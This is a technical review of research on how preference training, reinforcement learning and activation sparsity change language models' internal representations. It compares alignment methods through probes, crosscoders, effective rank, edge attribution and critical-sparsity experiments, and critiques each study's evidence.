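*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with PPO, GRPO and three newer methods. SimPO trains on pairs of responses like DPO but needs no frozen reference model. ORPO uses the SFT loss plus a penalty based on the odds of the preferred and rejected responses. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, using ideas from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses.

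The team applied each method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using LoRA on the attention blocks and variants of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the paper's "base" models are themselves aligned. The study therefore measures the effect of a further, fairly light round of preference training on an aligned model, not the effect of aligning a pretrained model for the first time.

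To see how clearly a model represents preferences, the team trained a linear probe at every layer to tell which of two responses was preferred, using 10,000 pairs. The probe's input was the difference between the model's activations at the end of each response. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, followed by the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that another language model grades out of 10.

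| Further training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% / 4.84 | 84.4% / 6.33 | 89.0% / 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% / 4.94 | 84.7% / 6.23 | 89.0% / 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% / 4.59 | 84.6% / 6.62 | 89.1% / 7.33 |
| GRPO | 81.8% / 4.69 | 94.6% / 6.36 | 94.8% / 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% / 4.70 | 95.8% / 6.31 | 97.0% / 7.28 |
| DPO | 76.7% / 4.70 | 80.3% / 6.45 | 84.7% / 7.39 |
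| ORPO | 76.9% / 4.70 | 78.6% / 2.12 | 85.4% / 5.41 |

In all three models, KTO and GRPO raised the accuracy of a probe that predicts preferences from the activations. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but barely changed it in SmolLM3. PPO and SimPO barely changed it.

MT-Bench scores did not rise and fall with probe accuracy. KTO raised probe accuracy by 8 to 16 points, but every MT-Bench score fell slightly. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about 4 points on Llama and Qwen, but both MT-Bench scores rose slightly. SimPO had the best Llama score and hardly changed probe accuracy. Apart from ORPO's results on Llama and Qwen, no method changed an MT-Bench score by more than 0.3 points, and with 80 graded answers per model, differences of that size may be noise.

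Even ORPO's failures don't match the probe results well. On Qwen, the probe detected preferences slightly more accurately after ORPO than after DPO (85.4% against 84.7%), but the ORPO model scored two points lower on MT-Bench. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it generates text. Distinguishing two finished responses is also a different task from producing a good one.

### Why the methods might differ

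Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to its ability to penalise undesirable responses more strongly than it rewards desirable ones. But they gave both kinds of response a weight of 1.0 in their runs, so unequal weights can't be the reason. They also argue that DPO and ORPO do harm because these methods treat pairs of responses as a classification problem, whereas PPO and SimPO improve the model iteratively. This misdescribes SimPO, which learned from the same fixed pairs as DPO and left the probe's accuracy unchanged.

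Differences in training settings may also explain some of these results. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which may have contributed to its collapse on Llama. Learning rate can't explain everything, because PPO changed the features little at six times DPO's rate, while KTO changed them the most at the same rate as DPO. The simplest explanation for SimPO's results may be that training barely altered the model.

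Some of KTO's lead could also come from its examples being easier to classify. The team drew the probe's examples from the version of UltraFeedback that corresponded to each method, but they report only one baseline per model. KTO's version contains separately labelled responses instead of pairs. Testing every model on the same held-out pairs would rule this out.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

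A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out which features changed without choosing them first, researchers can use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for this purpose in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version that reads the same text through a base model and a chat model. It combines the two activation vectors into a single list of latents f, and then reconstructs each model's activations separately:

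x̂(base) = Σⱼ fⱼuⱼ + b

x̂(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ + c

Latent j has the same strength fⱼ in both formulas but separate vectors, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model. If the two vectors are similar, both models represent the feature in the same way. If they have similar lengths but point in different directions, training has rotated the feature. If uⱼ is close to zero, the latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and chat training seems to have added it.

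Lindsey's score for this comparison is

½ (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖))

A latent's score is 0.5 when its base and chat vectors are equally long and 1 when its base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

### Features that falsely seem new

The original crosscoder encourages sparsity with an L1 penalty proportional to Σⱼ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only even when the base model has it too.

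They call the first "complete shrinkage." The penalty shortens every vector, and if a feature is weak in the base model, its base vector can shrink to zero. Suppose, for example, that a latent fires at strength 1, the reconstruction loss is squared error, and the penalty is 0.4 times the vector's length. If the feature's true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the best lengths for its chat and base vectors are 0.8 and 0. The feature then seems new, although the chat model has only strengthened it.

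The second problem, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. A shared latent with a base vector and a chat vector, each of length 1, has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when it fires at strength 1. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with only the base vector and the other with only the chat vector. Both would fire at strength 1 on the same inputs, giving the same reconstruction and a penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. Because the loss is the same either way, a single common feature can end up as one "base-only" and one "chat-only" latent.

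The proposed fix is BatchTopK, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active latents, averaged over a batch of inputs. A split pair counts as two latents towards that number and a shared latent counts as one, so training favours sharing. Removing the penalty also removes the pressure that shrank short vectors to zero.

The team introduced latent scaling to check whether a latent is specific to the chat model. They find the multiple of the latent's chat vector that best explains the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model, and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio close to 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio close to 1 means the feature is equally present in both. Applying this separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems occurred. A decoupled feature appears in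 the base reconstruction under other latents, while a shrunken one remains in the error.

On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the check. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, but most of them passed. These included latents for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation.

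The team also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added the chat vectors of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that scored highest on Lindsey's measure. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap in predictions and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high score didn't identify the more influential latents. The L1 crosscoder still captured the difference between the models about as well, since both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap when the team used all the latents.

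BatchTopK is also biased toward a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so it could miss some genuinely new features. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate budget, but this brought back decoupling and found no more genuine chat-only latents. They also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Their comparison covers everything that turned the base model into a chat model, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

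### Features under the six methods

Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to look for the changes behind their probe results. They report that every method preserved most features. In their account, DPO rotated many shared features away from their original directions, ORPO weakened them, and KTO kept them and added others that helped separate preferred from rejected responses.

These descriptions depend on how Sinha and colleagues sorted the latents. For each latent, they divide the length of the aligned model's vector by the combined length of both models' vectors. In 17 of their 18 runs, they set the cutoff for "aligned-only" at 0.5, so a latent qualifies if the aligned model's vector is the longer of the two. Minder and colleagues use a cutoff of about 0.83 on this scale for chat-only latents. The "aligned-only" category must therefore include features that both models share. Sinha and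 colleagues cite the work on false chat-only features but don't report a latent scaling check.

Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoders' latents were dead, meaning they no longer fired. In four of the six Llama runs, the crosscoder explained less than 75% of the variation in at least one model's activations, below the minimum the team had set for choosing a design. The exact share of features that each method rotated or weakened may therefore be unreliable.

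The evidence from SAEs is even weaker. Sinha and colleagues report training each SAE on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 98 updates. They also report raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates, so training would have ended before the warm-up did. They give the dictionary size as 4,096 latents but discuss latents numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

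They tracked one strongly active latent in each model and found that ORPO reduced its activation in Llama and Qwen. For Qwen, they report that its median activation fell by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't go below zero. They may mean that it fell to a quarter of its original value. A large fall would fit ORPO's poor test scores, but a single latent is little evidence about a model's features in general.

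The team also claims that preference training consistently makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct, but most of their comparisons use different layers before and after training. For Llama, the reconstruction error is 15 times higher after KTO, but this compares layer 11 of the starting model with layer 24 of the trained one. In the three cases where the layers match, the error rises by 7% for SimPO on Llama and 5% for KTO on Qwen, and is unchanged at the reported precision for KTO on SmolLM3. For Qwen, the error falls after four of the five methods with reported figures, though these comparisons also mostly use different layers. Testing the team's suggestion that training makes activations use more dimensions would require a direct measure, such as effective rank, at a fixed layer.

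The same problem undermines their claim that KTO and GRPO work through sparse, strongly active features. The team fixed the number of active latents at 64 per token, so only the strength of those latents could change. Their total strength was four times higher for KTO on Llama, but this again compares layer 24 with layer 11. On Qwen, where both measurements come from layer 24, the increase was 5%. At the same layer of Llama, the totals for GRPO and DPO were nearly the same (47.7 and 47.5), even though GRPO made preferences much easier to read and DPO made them harder to read.

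Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal tests, which would be the best way to connect these internal changes with performance. One such test could restore the weakened features in the Llama model trained with ORPO and run MT-Bench again. If the score recovered, the weakening of those features would be a plausible cause of the collapse; otherwise, it might just be another effect of training that went wrong.

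## Does post-training widen or narrow a model's range of representations?

Post-training is everything developers do to turn a pretrained model into an aligned one, including SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Two 2025 studies of how it changes the diversity inside a model seem to disagree about reinforcement learning, mostly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrows a model's representations. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it makes internal activity more varied.

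### Effective rank at each stage of training

Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1 8B through post-training. The research institute Ai2 built this model from Llama-3.1-8B using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Li and colleagues took the last layer's activations at the final token of each text and computed their effective rank, which is high when different texts produce activations spread evenly over many directions. The effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR.

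They studied pretraining using 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, but they don't say which texts they used for Tülu. This matters because a model's activations could become more uniform on maths problems while staying as varied as before on other texts.

The DPO result agrees with Yan and colleagues, who found that DPO made activations for different texts less alike. To explain it, Li and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as

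loss = −ln( e^r⁺ / (e^r⁺ + e^r⁻) )

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Contrastive losses for image models have the same form, and they tend to raise effective rank by pushing different examples apart. The analogy is loose, though. Those losses compare representations directly, while DPO compares the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, and a model could increase that margin without spreading out its activations.

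For SFT, the team suggests that the wider range of directions helps a model memorise its training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a higher effective rank, and after fine-tuning they did better on held-out examples from the same dataset but worse on a different one. This result only weakly supports the suggestion, because longer pretraining also changes many other things.

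A falling effective rank isn't necessarily bad either. During pretraining, the effective rank of Pythia and OLMo-2 models dropped briefly, grew two- to threefold, and then declined again. The Pythia models made most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, during the final decline.

Effective rank can also fall without any direction shrinking. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions, for an effective rank of 100. If the spread in one direction grows tenfold and the other 99 stay the same, that direction's variance grows a hundredfold and the effective rank drops to about 20. In pretrained models, the strongest directions seem to matter little for some tasks. Removing the ten strongest from Pythia-1B changed its accuracy on science questions from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten cut it to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among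 four options.

### More attempts can reverse the ranking

Li and colleagues looked for a behavioural effect of RLVR using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Sampling only k answers would give a noisy estimate, so they generate N answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the N are all wrong. The team used N = 512 and averaged over problems. If only one of the 512 answers is correct, pass@16 is 3% and pass@256 is 50%.

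On AMC-23, a set of American mathematics competition problems, the model trained with 2,400 steps of RLVR had a higher pass@16 than the DPO model it started from. But its pass@256 was lower than that of both the DPO model and an earlier RLVR checkpoint.

For example, suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, so its pass@k is 50% for any k. Another model solves each problem in 2% of attempts, so it scores about 28% at pass@16 but 99% at pass@256. The first model is more useful to someone who wants a single answer, and the second to someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically.

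Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational. RLVR also makes rewarded answers more likely, which reduces the variety of a model's attempts whether or not its effective rank changes. The reversal comes from one model on one test. Zhang and colleagues' AMC-23 scores are all multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests the test has only about 40 problems.

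### Which connections matter for an answer

Zhang and colleagues, a group at Tsinghua University, looked at the connections between a model's blocks. Each attention or feed-forward block reads the sum of the token embeddings and the outputs of earlier blocks, so they treat each earlier output's contribution to a later input as an edge in a graph. Removing every edge in turn to see how much the loss changes would be very slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all of these changes together:

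1. Let the model before training and the model after training answer the same maths questions. Keep questions that both answer correctly, with answers of similar length.
2. Cut the answers to a fixed fraction of their average length. The team used 3%, 10%, 30% and 50%.
3. Compute each model's loss on the tokens it generated itself.
4. Run one backward pass to find how sensitive this loss is to each block's input.
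5. For each edge, take the dot product of that sensitivity and the earlier block's output, and reverse its sign. The result estimates how much the loss would change without the edge.

For example, if an earlier output is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is (0.3, −0.1), the dot product is 0.5, so removing the edge should lower the loss by about 0.5. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which may be inaccurate when an edge makes a large contribution.

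The team summarised the edge scores in three ways. "Activation intensity" is the average absolute score. "Information complexity" is the entropy of the distribution of absolute scores, binned by size. The third, kurtosis, is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

They applied these measures to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. In each pair, the first model had been through SFT and the second had further training with GRPO, PPO or DPO. The table gives entropy before and after this further training on three maths datasets, and kurtosis on one of them. The answers are cut to 10% of their average length, the greatest length for which every pair has figures.

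| Model and further training | Entropy, MATH | Entropy, College Math | Entropy, GSM8K | Kurtosis, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 0.172 → 0.247 | 0.208 → 0.209 | 0.150 → 0.230 | 357 → 223 |
| Mistral, PPO | 0.141 → 0.209 | 0.165 → 0.161 | 0.084 → 0.149 | 451 → 307 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | 0.111 → 0.196 | 0.132 → 0.164 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 0.160 → 0.134 | 0.134 → 0.125 | 0.164 → 0.180 | 544 → 483 |

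Across all datasets and cuts, entropy rose in 24 of 30 comparisons with PPO or GRPO, but in only 6 of 11 with DPO. At the 10% cut on MATH, average edge strength grew by 14% to 24% with PPO or GRPO and fell by about 1% with DPO. However, DPO lowered kurtosis in all 11 comparisons, so it also made the models rely less on a few extreme edges.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. They expect training on the new answers generated during PPO and GRPO to use more varied pathways than training on DPO's mostly fixed pairs. But they tested DPO on only one model and never applied PPO or GRPO to the same starting point, so the difference could come from the model or its data. Despite its weaker internal effect, DPO raised Qwen2.5's MATH score from 75.7% to 82.6%, a slightly larger gain than DeepSeek-Math's with GRPO (46.2% to 52.6%).

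The team also tried to show that the internal changes cause better performance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the sampled answers more random. At 0.6, the internal measures changed more during the middle of training and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, they changed less and accuracy stalled around 36.5%. But temperature affects the quality of the whole training process, so it could have changed both the internal measures and the accuracy without one causing the other. The result also fits poorly with the sampling explanation, since more varied answers produced less internal diversity. The team responds that too much randomness makes the training signal noisy.

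### Two kinds of diversity

Effective rank can easily rise while the entropy of edge scores falls, or the reverse. Effective rank concerns the directions of activations in one layer, while edge entropy concerns how much connection strengths vary across the whole network.

Edge entropy measures how widely edge scores are spread across bins, not how evenly a model uses its connections. If ten edges all have a score of 1, they fall into one bin and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, even though the model uses them equally. If they have scores from 1 to 10 and each falls into its own bin, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. Most values in the table are near 0.2, which is what we would get if 95% of edges fell into one bin and 5% into another. The entropy also depends on the number and width of the bins, which the paper doesn't give.

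Another of Zhang and colleagues' measures is conceptually closer to effective rank. They correlated the edge scores for different questions and found that the scores became less alike after reinforcement learning and, to a lesser degree, after DPO. This measures how much connections vary across inputs, not how much the directions of activations vary.

The models and tasks also differ. Tülu is a general assistant that had already been trained with DPO before its reinforcement learning began. Zhang's models specialise in maths or had just been trained on it, and the measurements cover only the early part of answers that both versions got right. The Mistral model's rewards came from a learned model that scores each step, so its training wasn't strictly RLVR. Any of these differences might matter, but the conflict can be explained without them. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints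 and texts would show whether any conflict remains.

There is also reason to doubt the entropy result itself. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, repeated the three measurements on their own models and confirmed that reinforcement learning strengthens edges on average and lowers kurtosis. But entropy nearly collapsed in a model trained with GRPO and stayed high in an about equally capable model trained with their variant of GRPO. The evidence is therefore stronger for stronger connections and fewer extreme ones than for a general increase in diversity.

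### Changes in the weights

Activations can change a great deal even when the weights hardly do. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared the weights of models from eight families before and after post-training, in 29 training steps that included SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. They write each original weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

which describes a set of routes. Each route reads one input direction (a column of V), multiplies it by a singular value from the diagonal matrix Σ, and writes the result in one output direction (a column of U).

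This lets them split an update ΔW into three parts. The diagonal of UᵀΔWV changes the strength of existing routes. The off-diagonal entries connect existing input directions to different output directions. The remainder reads from or writes to directions outside the original routes.

The list of singular values hardly changed. Its cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case, and Qi and colleagues describe the effective rank of the weights as stable. (The cosine on its own would be weak evidence, because large singular values dominate it and small ones could change without affecting it much.)

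The effective rank of a model's activations can change even if the effective rank of its weights doesn't. Suppose inputs have a spread of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A matrix that multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 10 gives outputs with a spread of 1 on both, so their effective rank is 2. If training swaps the two multipliers, the spreads become 10 and 0.1, and the effective rank of the outputs falls to about 1. The matrix has singular values of 10 and 1 in both cases, so its own effective rank stays the same.

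To see which changes matter, Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part of each update and tested the models on five sets of maths problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had clearly helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. It often repeated its reasoning, and wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46. The other results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the diagonal part was about 1% of the update or less, measured by squared size, in all but two of the training sequences, and removing so little would rarely do much harm.

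Reinforcement learning also changes few weights. Qi and colleagues cite work by Mukherjee and colleagues showing that it updates 5% to 30% of a model's parameters across seven algorithms. When Qi and colleagues compared SFT with the reinforcement learning that followed it, the reinforcement learning update was 0.4% to 17% as large as the two updates combined. This kind of sparsity differs from activation sparsity and weight sparsity because an unchanged weight still takes part in every computation, and the updated model can have as many nonzero weights and active neurons as before.

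The order of training may explain the small size of these updates better than the method does. Qi and colleagues ran SFT and GRPO from the same model, Qwen3-14B, under controlled conditions, and the two updates were nearly identical in direction and size.

### Variety in a model's answers

Users notice the diversity of a model's answers, which can change without any change in its representations. Before sampling a token, a model turns its last activations into scores. Dividing the scores by a higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but the activations for any given text stay the same. Effective rank also compares activations for different prompts, while output diversity usually refers to different answers to one prompt.

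Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who introduced a method called Soft Preference Learning, blame preference training's KL penalty for the loss of variety in aligned models' answers. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from those of the reference model, π₀. Standard preference training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

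and the solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

A small β exaggerates differences in reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both with equal probability. Under DPO's model of preferences, the difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the trained model favours A by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it gives A about 98% of the time. Without the penalty that β controls, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

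Soft Preference Learning splits the penalty into two parts, since KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy. The cross-entropy part keeps answers close to what the reference model would say, and the entropy part rewards variety. Giving entropy its own weight α changes the solution to

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(β/α) · e^(r(x, y)/α)

With β still at 0.1 and α at 1, the model in the example gives A 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. Mathematically, this is the original solution with a higher temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts one token at a time, so unlikely tokens can add up to a poor answer. Slocum and co-authors report more varied outputs and higher accuracy on hard problems when the model has many attempts. This suggests that developers can recover some of the variety without deliberately changing a model's features.

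### Less shared control between tasks

Tan and colleagues come closest to testing whether more internal diversity improves results, but their method, CD-RFT, doesn't target the diversity of activations. It aims to make different tasks depend on different parts of a model. They multiply the output of each attention or feed-forward block k by a gate gₖ, normally set to 1, and measure how sensitive correct answers are to the gate:

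control of block k over task m = (1/ℓₘ) · ∂ℓₘ/∂gₖ

Here ℓₘ is the average log-probability of correct answers to task m. A block can have a large output but little control if its output points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

Each model has three lists of control values, one each for maths, code and logic. The team arranges them as the rows of a matrix C and computes the largest eigenvalue of CCᵀ as a share of the sum of all its eigenvalues. This share is 100% if the three lists point in the same direction and 33% if they are orthogonal and equally long. CD-RFT is GRPO with an added penalty on an approximation of this share. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained before this training. "Hard" means the three hardest maths tests, and pass@k is for large k.

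| Training | Shared control | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 35.9% | 84.7% | 56.6% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 81.1% | 40.4% | 86.4% | 57.0% |
| CD-RFT without KL penalty | 68.9% | 41.7% | 87.5% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 79.5% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
| CD-RFT with KL penalty | 73.4% | 39.5% | 87.6% | 63.4% |

CD-RFT lowered shared control and improved every average in both settings. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised pass@k on all five tests and pass@1 on four. The improvement on hard problems is large enough to be interesting because Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning fell behind there.

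But activations stayed almost completely shared between tasks in every model. The same eigenvalue measure, applied to the size of each block's output, was about 99.6%. CD-RFT therefore provides no evidence that making activations more diverse helps.

Separate control is also only loosely linked to better results. Without the KL penalty, shared control fell by 12 points and hard pass@k rose by 3.6. With the penalty, shared control fell by only 6 points, but hard pass@k rose by 8.1. A stricter target of 55% shared control gave worse pass@1 and pass@k than looser targets. CD-RFT also makes up to 12 extra updates after each normal training step, which could act as regularisation. Making the same number of updates with a penalty unrelated to shared control would test this.

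## How much activation sparsity can a model bear before performance falls?

Researchers can make a model's activations sparse by silencing weak neurons after training, without letting the weights adapt, or by training the model to be sparse from the start. In finished models with SiLU or GELU blocks, they can silence roughly 44% to 84% of feed-forward neurons on each token before benchmark accuracy falls by 1%. In models trained with ReLU or squared ReLU, over 90% of activations can be exactly zero. Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmark accuracy and perplexity, and the one direct test of instruction following gave much less favourable results.

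### Silencing neurons in a finished model

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. For every token and layer, their top-p rule keeps the activations with the largest absolute values until those values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has the activations 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, whose absolute values sum to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps 5 and −3, so sparsity is 60%. With p = 0.9, it also keeps 1, and sparsity is 40%.

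The team applied the same p to all layers, tried a range of values, and measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks, including commonsense questions, reading comprehension and TriviaQA. They defined critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Keeping a fixed number of activations instead gave nearly the same results.

The sparsity a model can bear depends more on which numbers the rule sets to zero. In the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, critical sparsity was 74% for the neurons' outputs (gate times value), but only 53% for the gates alone and 51% for the block's input. But the outputs' sparsity is the hardest to exploit, because finding out which outputs are small requires computing the gates and values first, which is over two-thirds of the block's work. To save that work, developers need a separate predictor of which neurons will matter.

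Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity. Critical sparsity for the neurons' outputs rose from 50% in the pretrained Gemma 3 1B to 74% in the 27B model, and from 44% in the 1B Llama model to 52% in the 8B model. The pattern was irregular in Qwen2.5, with 71% for the 3B model and 66% for the 32B model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's depth and width don't grow in step.

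They also report that effective rank, divided by the number of dimensions, falls as models grow, and they take this as evidence that larger models have more redundancy. The fall may be partly an artefact, because they computed effective rank separately for each batch of text, and it can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. With a batch of 1,000 tokens, the ratio could be at most about 14% for the 6,912 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 1B and about 5% for the 21,504 in a layer of the 27B model, even if both used every direction available. Effective rank was also about the same for gates as for the neurons' outputs, although gates tolerate much less sparsity. They conclude that effective rank alone may not be enough to predict how much sparsity a model can bear.

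Critical sparsity also varies by task. A model tends to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where it is more accurate, but the trend is loose. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Its critical sparsity was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, 56% on the harder ARC science questions, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A sparsity level that preserves average performance can therefore still reduce performance on a particular task.

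### Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions

The same experiments are the broadest comparison of pretrained and aligned models. The table gives critical sparsity for the neurons' outputs.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
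| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

In the larger Gemma and Llama models, instruction tuning raised critical sparsity by about 10 percentage points. The tuned Gemma 3 27B needed 16% of its neurons on a typical token, compared with 26% for the pretrained version. In Qwen2.5, however, four of the six tuned models tolerated less sparsity than their pretrained versions, and critical sparsity fell by 11 points in the 3B model. These results contradict Szatkowski and colleagues' claim that the differences between pretrained and tuned versions are consistent across all the architectures they tested.

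Some of the differences may be noise. If a model averages 65% on the benchmarks, the 99% criterion allows a fall of only 0.65 points, so a small fluctuation in test scores could shift the critical sparsity considerably. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gains in Gemma and Llama, which are large and grow with model size. But the instruction-tuned versions went through all of their developers' post-training, so the gains can't be attributed to SFT, preference training or any other single step. A higher critical sparsity also doesn't mean that tuning made the activations themselves sparser. Tuning might instead widen the margin between a model's top answer and the alternatives, so that the same error from missing neurons changes fewer answers.

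The team also compared two aligned versions of Qwen3-4B: Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. Both had to write out their answers. The Thinking version was slightly more robust to sparsity on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and moderate sparsity improved its score a little on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the Thinking version deteriorated faster than Instruct. Sparsity made its answers longer, and more of them reached the length limit that the team set to save computation.

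Some of those answers might have succeeded under a higher limit, but longer answers also take more computation. If sparsity cuts the computation per token by 30% and answers become 40% longer, the total saving is only 2%. Benchmarks that score a single token or a fixed list of options can't measure this increase in length.

### How much larger must a sparse model be?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, trained models with sparse activations from the start. (A different team proposed suppressing monosemantic neurons.) Their method keeps the K largest entries in the input to every weight matrix, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, and sets the rest to zero. Ordinary training would send no signal back through the zeroed entries, and updates to early layers would become very small. Q-Sparse uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the zeroing step when computing updates,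 so the zeroed entries still receive a training signal.

The team trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the training loss of a model with N parameters and sparsity S:

L(N, S) = E + A(S) / N^α

A(S) = B + C · exp(β / (1 − S))

The constants are E = 1.86, B = 0.01, C = 1.89, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05. E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and sparsity (S) affects only the loss above E. For a fixed model size, loss rises slowly with S at first and then steeply as S approaches 1.

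A sparse model matches a dense one with N₀ parameters when A(S)/N^α equals A(0)/N₀^α, so

N / N₀ = ( A(S) / A(0) )^(1/α)

With these constants, A(0) is 1.997, A(0.5) is 2.099 and A(0.8) is 2.437. Since 1/α is 10, small differences in A become large differences in size:

| Sparsity | Total parameters needed, relative to the dense model | Active parameters, relative to the dense model |
|---|---|---|
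| 50% | 1.64 times | 0.82 times |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 1.46 times |

At 50% sparsity, a model needs 64% more parameters to match the dense model, but it uses 18% fewer of them on each token. At 80%, it has to be 7.3 times as large and uses more parameters per token than the dense model. The 7.3 is approximate because the published constants, α and β, are given to only a few digits. Other values that round to the same constants give between about 5.5 and 10.

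Wang and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of active parameters, loss is lowest at 45.58% sparsity, where the model has 1.84 times as many total parameters as active ones. There is an optimum because more sparsity allows a larger model for the same computation but makes each parameter less effective. Since B is so small, the best active share is close to β/α. The published constants give 0.5, or about 50% sparsity, and the difference from 45.58% is probably due to rounding. For models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, the optimum is 61.25% sparsity.

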